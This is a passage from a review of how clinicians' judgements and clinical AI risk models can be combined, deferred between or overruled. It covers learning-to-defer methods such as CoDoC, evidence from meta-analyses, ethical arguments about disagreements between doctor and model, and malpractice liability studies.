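If the two estimates' errors are uncorrelated, even an equal average has a smaller typical error than the model's 6.0. The less accurate estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here 6/10. At a correlation of 0.6, the clinician's estimate should therefore get no weight, and an equal average is worse than the model alone. Clinicians and models often rely on the same blood results, so their errors may well be correlated.

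Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so the weights have to come from past outcomes. A regression finds them:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × (log odds of model's estimate) + c × (log odds of clinician's estimate)

If c is close to zero, the clinician's estimate adds little to the model's. Unlike an average, the regression can give an answer outside the range of the two estimates, such as the 62% implied by two independent estimates of 30% in the earlier ward example. The gains in real data have been modest. Combining the estimates this way raised the model's AUROC by 0.01 in the study of older emergency patients and by 0.03 in the study of chest x-rays.

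Some researchers use round weights instead. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test on 100 cases. In half of them, the fetus lacked the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The AI's weight in the combined score was 0.7 alongside a junior doctor and 0.5 alongside a senior one. Senior doctors alone were right in 96.8% of cases, the AI in 97% and the two together in 98.1%. Gains of about one percentage point on 100 cases are too small to show whether these weights were good.

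The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* provides stronger evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. It reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were the most accurate, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. But the people and the AI systems were given the same facts about each case, and they had to name a disease rather than estimate a risk.

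### Flagging on either opinion or on both

Overlapping mistakes matter just as much when the clinician and the model only flag patients. In the example of 100 patients, each makes 16 mistakes, 6 of them on the same patients. The table shows what would happen if they shared all their mistakes or none.

| Shared mistakes | Flag on either opinion | Require both |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 20 flagged, 7 die | 20 flagged, 7 die |
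| 6 of 16 | 30 flagged, 9 die | 10 flagged, 5 die |
| None | 36 flagged, 10 die | 4 flagged, 4 die |

A ward can flag a patient when either the clinician or the model predicts death, or only when both do. Which rule is better depends on the ward's threshold for acting, but the choice matters less when the clinician and the model share more of their mistakes. If they share none, the first rule catches every death and the second produces no false alarms, whereas a second opinion that repeats every mistake changes nothing.

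### Passing a case to the clinician

Averaging needs a clinician's opinion on every patient, and so do both of these rules. Deferral is an arrangement in which the model decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. It should pass on a case when

model's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the consultation

The loss measures the harm done by a mistake, so failing to predict a death would normally count for more than a false alarm. Each patient is assigned the model's loss if the model decides, or the clinician's loss plus the consultation cost if the clinician decides. The aim is to minimise the average over all patients.

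Suppose a hospital has 100 patients of each of three types, all mistakes are equally bad, and one mistake is as bad as 20 consultations.

| Type of patient | Model's mistakes | Clinician's mistakes | Clinician's mistakes plus consultations | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 13 | Model |
| B | 30 | 15 | 20 | Clinician |
| C | 20 | 17 | 22 | Model |

The total cost is 55 if either the model or clinicians decide every case, and 45 with deferral. Deferral leads to 40 mistakes, the same number as clinicians would make alone, but uses a third of the consultations. A model shouldn't simply defer whenever it is unsure. For example, the model is wrong about a fifth of type C patients, but clinicians are hardly better, so their time is better spent on other patients.

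The pathway in which physicians answer the surprise question only for patients at intermediate risk is a simple form of deferral. So is the policy of consulting physicians only about groups of bleeding patients whom a score can't tell apart.

A deferral rule uses only recorded data. It can learn that clinicians do better with a certain type of patient, but it can't refer a particular patient to a clinician because their skin has just turned grey, unless someone has recorded the change. This matters more on a ward, where a nurse will see the patient anyway and should be able to raise the alarm, than for an x-ray, which a radiologist sees only if someone sends it.

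### Training the model and the rule together

One way to build a deferral rule is to train a model as usual, train a second model to predict when clinicians are right, and assign each case to the clinician or the first model, whichever looks more reliable. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out a weakness. Suppose clinicians are always right about the larger of two groups of patients, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. If it is trained on everyone, it may do badly on both. Concentrating its training on the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the clinicians would work better.

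Their method therefore trains the model and the rule together, by adding "defer" as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no prediction, the model divides a total of 1 between "ill", "not ill" and "defer", and chooses the answer with the largest share. For each past patient, training tries to reduce

loss = −log(share for the correct answer) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log(share for "defer")

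The model can reduce the loss by giving the correct answer a larger share. Giving "defer" a larger share also reduces the loss, but only if the clinician was right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if the model's form is unrestricted, minimising this loss gives the best deferral rule when all mistakes are equally serious and consulting a clinician carries no penalty. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain record are ill and that clinicians are right about 80% of them. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns shares of 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 to "ill", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 to "not ill" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 to "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the clinician decides. An adjustable setting gives less weight to patients whom clinicians get right, so that the model concentrates on the others.

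In simulated data with two such groups, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the two parts separately. The gain was smaller on chest x-rays, where joint training raised the best achievable AUROC by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition. The x-rays were real, but the radiologists were simulated to be always right when the image showed a medical device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Real radiologists' strengths are unlikely to follow such a clear marker, so real gains may be smaller.

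Deferral may also save less time than expected. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* tested it on identifying patients with other illnesses from structured medical records. The paper measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The two versions of deferral had to pass 49% and 54% of patients to a clinician to raise the score from 0.70 to 0.82.

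### CoDoC

Joint training is no use to a hospital that has bought a finished model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC that needs only the model's score for each image:

1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
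2. Estimate how often clinicians were right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. Smooth the results across neighbouring scores, because there may be few cases at each one.
3. Choose how to trade missed disease against false alarms, and find the range of scores where clinicians do better than the model.
4. If a new patient's score falls in that range, a clinician reads the image. Otherwise the model's answer stands.

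The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the English screening programme, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally look at each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
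| CoDoC with first reader, fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, more cancers found | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The most impressive result is in the fifth row, where CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, raised fewer false alarms, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary puts the reduction in false alarms at 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

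Two of the paper's other claims call for caution. Dvijotham and colleagues count specificity as preserved in the last row, where CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. They do so because their test tolerated a drop of up to five percentage points, which would more than double the false alarms. They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload, but by the table's figures it would have found about 13 fewer cancers.

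CoDoC also worked with another developer's model in New York, where specificity rose from 84.5% for radiologists to 90.9% at the same sensitivity, with about half the readings. In Bangladesh, the researchers tried it with five commercial systems that read chest x-rays to decide who needs a tuberculosis test. It improved specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the system alone, but brought no significant gain for the two most accurate. Even a very flexible rule trained on the test data itself hardly improved on those two systems, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much.

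All these results come from old images that clinicians had already read in the ordinary way. Nobody used CoDoC to decide which images clinicians should read. Google funded the work and employed many of the researchers.

### Deferral since CoDoC

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to scans of liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Deferral reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

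In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested deferral with real radiologists' answers on the 324 chest x-rays from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary deferral reached only 92.0%. When the researchers added a third option, in which the radiologist decides after seeing the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases passed to a radiologist.

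This gain is remarkable but slightly suspicious, because a version of the rule that knew only which abnormality was in question, and nothing about the image, did just as well. That version can only assign each abnormality to one of the three options, so to gain five points, the options' accuracy would have to differ greatly between abnormalities even though their averages are almost identical. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists into one imaginary reader, because different radiologists had read different images. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the radiologists, but for those the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of seeing them.

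Hospitals may also be slow to adopt such systems. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes clinical workflows as resistant to change and clinicians as often reluctant to spend time interacting with AI.

### Withholding unreliable predictions

A more cautious arrangement leaves every decision with the clinician but hides the model's estimate when it is likely to be wrong. One way to identify such cases is to build a second model from the same data and see where the two disagree. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a test of this method on GRACE, a score that estimates the risk of death after a heart attack. GRACE did little better than guessing among the 1% of patients for whom the two models disagreed most, but it still performed well among the other 99%. Because both models came from the same data, strong disagreement suggests that the data contain too little information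 about such patients. A warning for one patient in a hundred adds little burden, but it won't catch errors that the two models share.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports a simulation of what happens when a hospital hides doubtful predictions. The researchers used emergency records from Boston and Nashville to predict death or intensive care, and return visits within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated their responses to the model, using rules based on earlier studies of responses to alerts and predictions. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it predicted a worse outcome than they had. They always accepted such predictions for patients who were elderly, had many illnesses, took many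 medicines or had a severe complaint, and accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else.

The study also measured fairness by comparing sensitivity and false-alarm rates between groups defined by race, age and sex. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, and false-alarm rates are 20% and 26%, the unfairness score is the average of the two gaps, or 0.08. Where the model was more accurate than clinicians, clinicians who saw only the predictions that passed the audit did better than clinicians alone, and fairness was no worse. Where clinicians were more accurate, they were fairer on their own or about as fair.

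The first result is fairly easy to achieve, since clinicians who often follow a better model should improve anyway. A more demanding test is whether hiding some predictions works better than showing them all. The auditor also learned from predictions about the patients the model was trained on, and models usually make fewer mistakes on those patients than on new ones. The simulation can't show how real clinicians would interpret a missing score, which some might take as reassurance.

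Deferring some cases to a person can also make decisions less fair than if either the model or the person decided them all. Mozannar and Sontag used tweets to test a rule that passed some decisions about offensive language to a simulated reviewer. The model's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 0.23 higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. This gap was 0.03 for the reviewer and 0.45 for the two combined, because the combined gap depends on which cases each one decides. A hospital therefore has to check the fairness of the combined decisions as well as that of the model and the clinicians separately.

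### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Person and AI together, compared with | g (95% interval) |
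|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where the person was better | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| The same, tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| The same, tasks that create something | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the pair on average did better than either alone. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at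 judging when to trust the AI.

The average probably makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because whichever side performs better in an experiment tends to have been helped by chance. It is also weak evidence about formulas and deferral rules, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, as in the experiments with radiologists. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

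Neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations were associated with better results from combining human and AI judgements when participants learned whether they had been right, and worse results when they didn't. The researchers call for experiments to confirm this.

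In October 2026 the same team published a larger review in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and carried out mostly by AI agents (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, though other features of those experiments might explain that. The review excluded simple predictive models, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

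Reviews of health care alone are somewhat more mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, which is some evidence against deferral. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported a benefit but usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

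### How a deferral rule could fail in practice

A deferral rule relies on clinicians being as accurate on the cases it sends them as clinicians were in the past, when they saw every case. More than 98% of the women in the English mammography data had no cancer, and a reader who sees only the doubtful images might recall women more readily, tire sooner or lose practice with ordinary images. But more time for each image could make the reader more accurate. In the example with three types of patient, deferring type B patients stops being worthwhile if clinicians' mistakes rise from 15 to 25 in 100. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed to measure the real benefit, partly because clinicians may behave differently when they work with AI.

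The rule also requires past cases with both a clinician's judgement and a reliable outcome. Screening programmes have these, because someone reads every image and follow-up reveals most of the cancers. Doctors on hospital wards rarely record their estimate of a patient's risk of death, so a developer would have to infer it from their decisions. The developer would also face the problem of selective labels if the outcome was known only for patients whom doctors had tested. Where few judgements exist, Mozannar and Sontag offer a partial solution, which is to train a model to predict when the expert will be wrong and use its predictions for the cases the expert hasn't judged. In a test on everyday photographs, with expert labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images, the combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated expert alone.

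Once deferral begins, the hospital stops collecting clinicians' opinions on the cases that the model handles. If clinicians improve or the model deteriorates on those cases, nobody will have the data to see that the deferral rule is out of date. Sending clinicians a small random sample of those cases would provide that data, but would take some of their time.

A rule from one hospital may also be wrong for another, because the patients, the equipment and the clinicians all differ. CoDoC did well with readers whose opinions it had not trained on, but they worked in the same screening programme. The English mammography model was less accurate when the researchers took it to an American screening centre. CoDoC still improved specificity by 3.2 percentage points over the local radiologists and cut readings by 55%, but only after the researchers refitted the rule with thousands of local cases.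 They report that 40 cases were enough for some improvement. A hospital should at least run the rule on its own past cases before using it. For two of the five tuberculosis systems, this check would have shown that the clinic was better off without deferral.

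## Who should give way: ethical and legal arguments

Most of the systems that researchers have tested leave the final decision to a clinician who has seen the model's output. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about what that clinician ought to do when the model disagrees. Two invented patients help to test their answers. One looks well, but the model puts the risk of getting worse within a day at 30%. The other has an estimated risk of only 2%, but the nurse is worried. Suppose that similar patients in the past fared as follows:

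| Model's estimate | Bedside impression | Patients | Got worse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Looks ill | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 30% | Looks well | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 2% | Nurse worried | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 2% | Nurse not worried | 950 | 10 | 1% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but both patients have a risk of 20% when the bedside impression is also taken into account. As in the example of 100 patients, a risk of 20% justifies extra observations but not a dangerous drug. This holds whether the model or the clinician is the better judge overall. But wards rarely have such a table, so the ethical arguments are mostly about what to do without one.

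### A model that gives no reasons

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) start from how doctors settle disagreements with one another. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to judge a question. On the "equal weight" view, a doctor who learns that a peer has drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence should become less confident. The two can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide they need another test.

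A model can't discuss a disagreement with a doctor. It finds associations in data, and the doctor's arguments won't change its answer. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools solve the problem, because the doctor still has to supply the medical interpretation. They conclude that the model is not a peer. But the doctor can't simply ignore a system that is usually accurate, and so becomes responsible for a choice that is hard to justify whether they follow the system or overrule it.

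They compare this to a case where a colleague with a good record gives a different diagnosis from the doctor's and then dies before explaining it. They think the doctor should not just adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but a sensible doctor would still examine the patient again.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues similarly that a model is not a moral agent, so a clinician can't transfer accountability to it. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the model's output is poor evidence. A thermometer reading comes without reasons too, and doctors still use it as evidence. Kempt and Nagel accept that a model can provide additional evidence, but they don't think its general track record can settle a particular dispute. Yet that record is most of what a doctor can use to judge a risk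 estimate. In the example, 12 of the 60 patients who looked well got worse, whether or not anyone could explain their scores.

Demanding reasons also causes trouble in the second patient's case, because the nurse may be unable to explain the worry. If long experience makes an unexplained worry worth acting on, a good record should also count in favour of an unexplained score. But the nurse has the advantage of being able to go back to the bedside and look for whatever the doctor asks about.

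### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician has to give an opinion if the model contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. If the model confirms the diagnosis, nobody needs to do anything more. This keeps responsibility with people and takes up a second physician's time only when there is a disagreement.

Kempt (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, points out a loophole in which a doctor could look at the model's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. One of his remedies is software that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, much as in the Maastricht trial.

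The rule is harder to apply to risk estimates than to diagnoses, because a risk of 12% doesn't clearly contradict "fairly low" the way "clot" contradicts "no clot". In the Maastricht trial, the score was higher or lower than the physician expected for 51% of patients, so a strict version of the rule would require a second physician for about half of patients. A hospital could instead apply the rule only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold.

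A second doctor will see the same healthy-looking patient and may well make the same mistake. The second opinion is more useful if that doctor also reads the old results that may have raised the score. The rule may not apply to the other patient. If the doctor in charge thinks that patient is fine, the doctor and the model agree, and the rule requires nothing further even though the nurse is worried.

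Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement between a doctor and a model carries the same burden of proof as disagreement. A doctor and a model can agree for different reasons and both be wrong.

In practice, doctors may already do something close to what Kempt and Nagel recommend. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* reports how cardiologists said they would respond if an AI system contradicted their judgement about coronary artery disease. Most often they said they would order more investigations, and many said they would consult a colleague. These are stated intentions, which busy doctors may not always carry out.

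### Deferring to the more reliable source

If a model is right more often than the doctor, the simplest policy is to follow it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes two versions of this view. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who wants the correct answer should adopt a superior system's verdict, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree with similar confidence. They think it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the algorithm has probably learned from several experts.

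In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, keeping a person in the loop to correct its errors is likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics. Emanuel expects doctors to make more mistakes when they overrule AI (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). The essay is mainly about language models that diagnose and prescribe. One co-author is the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm, Khosla Ventures, has posted the essay online.

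The review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports part of this claim, at least on average and for tasks where the AI outperformed people. Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that medicine's long experience of trying to improve care quality is a reason for caution.

Deferring to the model works fairly well for the patient who looks well. The doctor would act on a risk of 30% when the true figure is 20%, but that difference doesn't change whether extra observations are worthwhile. Deferring works badly for the second patient, because a ward that followed the 2% estimate would ignore all 50 patients who worried a nurse, 10 of whom got worse. This would be a mistake even if the model predicted far better than nurses overall, because its 2% is an average over patients who did and didn't worry a nurse.

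A ward could therefore do a quick check whenever the score is high or the nurse is worried, so that a low score would not override the nurse's concern. The drawback in this example is 40 checks on patients who worried the nurse but stayed stable.

### Disagreement as something to investigate

Pozzi and colleagues argue that neither the doctor nor the algorithm should give way as a general rule. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drug treatment. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Studies disagree about whether such small clots need treatment, and guidelines leave room for judgement.

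They argue that deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion share four assumptions:

- Doctors should always resolve a disagreement with a model.
- Whoever has more authority on the question should settle it.
- Agreement between a doctor and a model is unproblematic.
- A doctor and a model that disagree are opponents.

Against the first, they argue that a disagreement can reveal real uncertainty and make a doctor more careful. Against the second, they use a philosophical definition of authority, on which accepting an authority's view means setting other evidence aside. They argue that a doctor shouldn't do that with the model's output or with their own first impression. Against the third, they make the same objection as Jongsma and Sand. Against the fourth, they point out that good colleagues often disagree, and that two sources using different evidence can complement each other.

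The right response depends on why the doctor and the system disagree. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, such as the patient's appearance, or may weigh the same evidence differently. The disagreement may also be about values, since the system's recommendation in the example guards against the clot, while the doctor is trying to avoid a bleed. The doctor could repeat a test, consult a specialist or choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can cover every kind of disagreement.

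This leads to sensible advice about both test patients. The doctor of the patient who looks well would try to find out what raised the score, which might be old blood results that nobody had read or an order for a test whose result was normal. The other patient's nurse has probably seen something that isn't in the record, so the low score is no reason to dismiss the worry.

But the approach asks clinicians to weigh each output in context, and radiologists who tried this with AI probabilities were no more accurate on average. Looking for further evidence may work better than combining two estimates mentally. A compromise isn't automatically safer. A short course of blood thinners can still cause bleeding and may not fully treat the clot, so whether it is better than both original plans is a medical question. A night doctor with 40 patients can't investigate every disagreement, which is a practical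 reason to have a protocol, even an imperfect one.

### What the rules say about human review

Laws and guidelines are clearer about who may overrule a model than about when they should. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Pozzi and colleagues quote, requires that the people assigned to oversee a "high-risk" system be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if EU device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic AI tools. Article 14 doesn't specify which disagreements justify overriding the model.

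In the United States, the American Medical Association recommends that, with few exceptions, medical decisions involve a person who can override the model. The association is a professional body, so this is not a legal requirement. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration is considering a new framework for AI-enabled medical devices but oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a device.

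The power to override can also leave the doctor with the blame. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended.

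Courts could also blame a doctor for not following a model. Berz argues that under English law, declining to follow a statistically superior system is not automatically negligent. The test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz thinks doctors should have a duty to rely on a model only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its output.

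### What mock jurors decided

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a news report of 23 November, draws on a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate.

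| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, jurors told how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

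In every version, the radiologist had missed a real abnormality and the patient had come to harm. The study therefore measures the legal risk of overriding a correct alarm. It does not cover doctors who ignore a false one, few of whom would end up in court. The participants also judged hypothetical cases, and some might decide differently in a real trial.

In a different experiment, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of contradicting AI from the effect of giving unusual treatment (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Each scenario involved a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have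 made the same decision. They were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who were included because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
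| German adults, nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues stress that participants rated doctors about equally whether they accepted or rejected nonstandard advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern in the same experiment with 2,000 American adults. But participants tended to favour both following the AI and giving the standard dose, and a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice does only the second, so the two effects may cancel out. Each row of the table compares doctors who gave the same dose, and those who went against the AI were rated lower. Among American adults, their ratings were lower by 0.42 points with either dose. The gaps for German adults with the nonstandard dose and German physicians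 with the standard one could be due to chance. All the average ratings are above the midpoint of 4, so participants usually thought that a careful doctor could have made the decision.

### Agreeing for legal reasons

A doctor who thinks an alert is wrong may still accept it, because a recorded "disagree" would look bad in court if the patient died. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) cites earlier evidence that perceived legal risk affects which tests physicians order and how often they refer patients to specialists. Such concerns could plausibly affect how they answer alerts too, but the mock-jury studies don't show this, because they measured jurors' reactions and not doctors' behaviour.

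If doctors protect themselves by recording agreement with alerts they think are wrong, hospitals' records of agreement become less informative. Suppose doctors privately disagree with 40 of 100 alerts, and 4 of those 40 patients die, compared with 24 of the other 60. If doctors record agreement in a random half of the 40 cases, recorded agreement rises from 60% to 80% although nobody has changed their mind. The death rate among patients with recorded agreement falls from 40% to 32.5%, so "agree" becomes a weaker sign of danger. A hospital that used these answers to retrain its model would be counting some alerts as accepted when doctors thought they were wrong.

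Low scores may create similar pressure. Jurors were slightly less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI. A doctor who is unsure about the nurse's worry might therefore feel safer following a reassuring score, though no study here tested what jurors think of a doctor who ignored a nurse.

Asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's result could make the record more honest and protect the doctor. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up to the brain bleed study, presented jurors with a case in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Some jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical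 malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist after a single reading and 53% after two.

The first reading would also give researchers an opinion the AI could not have influenced, provided the hospital stores it separately from the second. But reading every scan twice takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.
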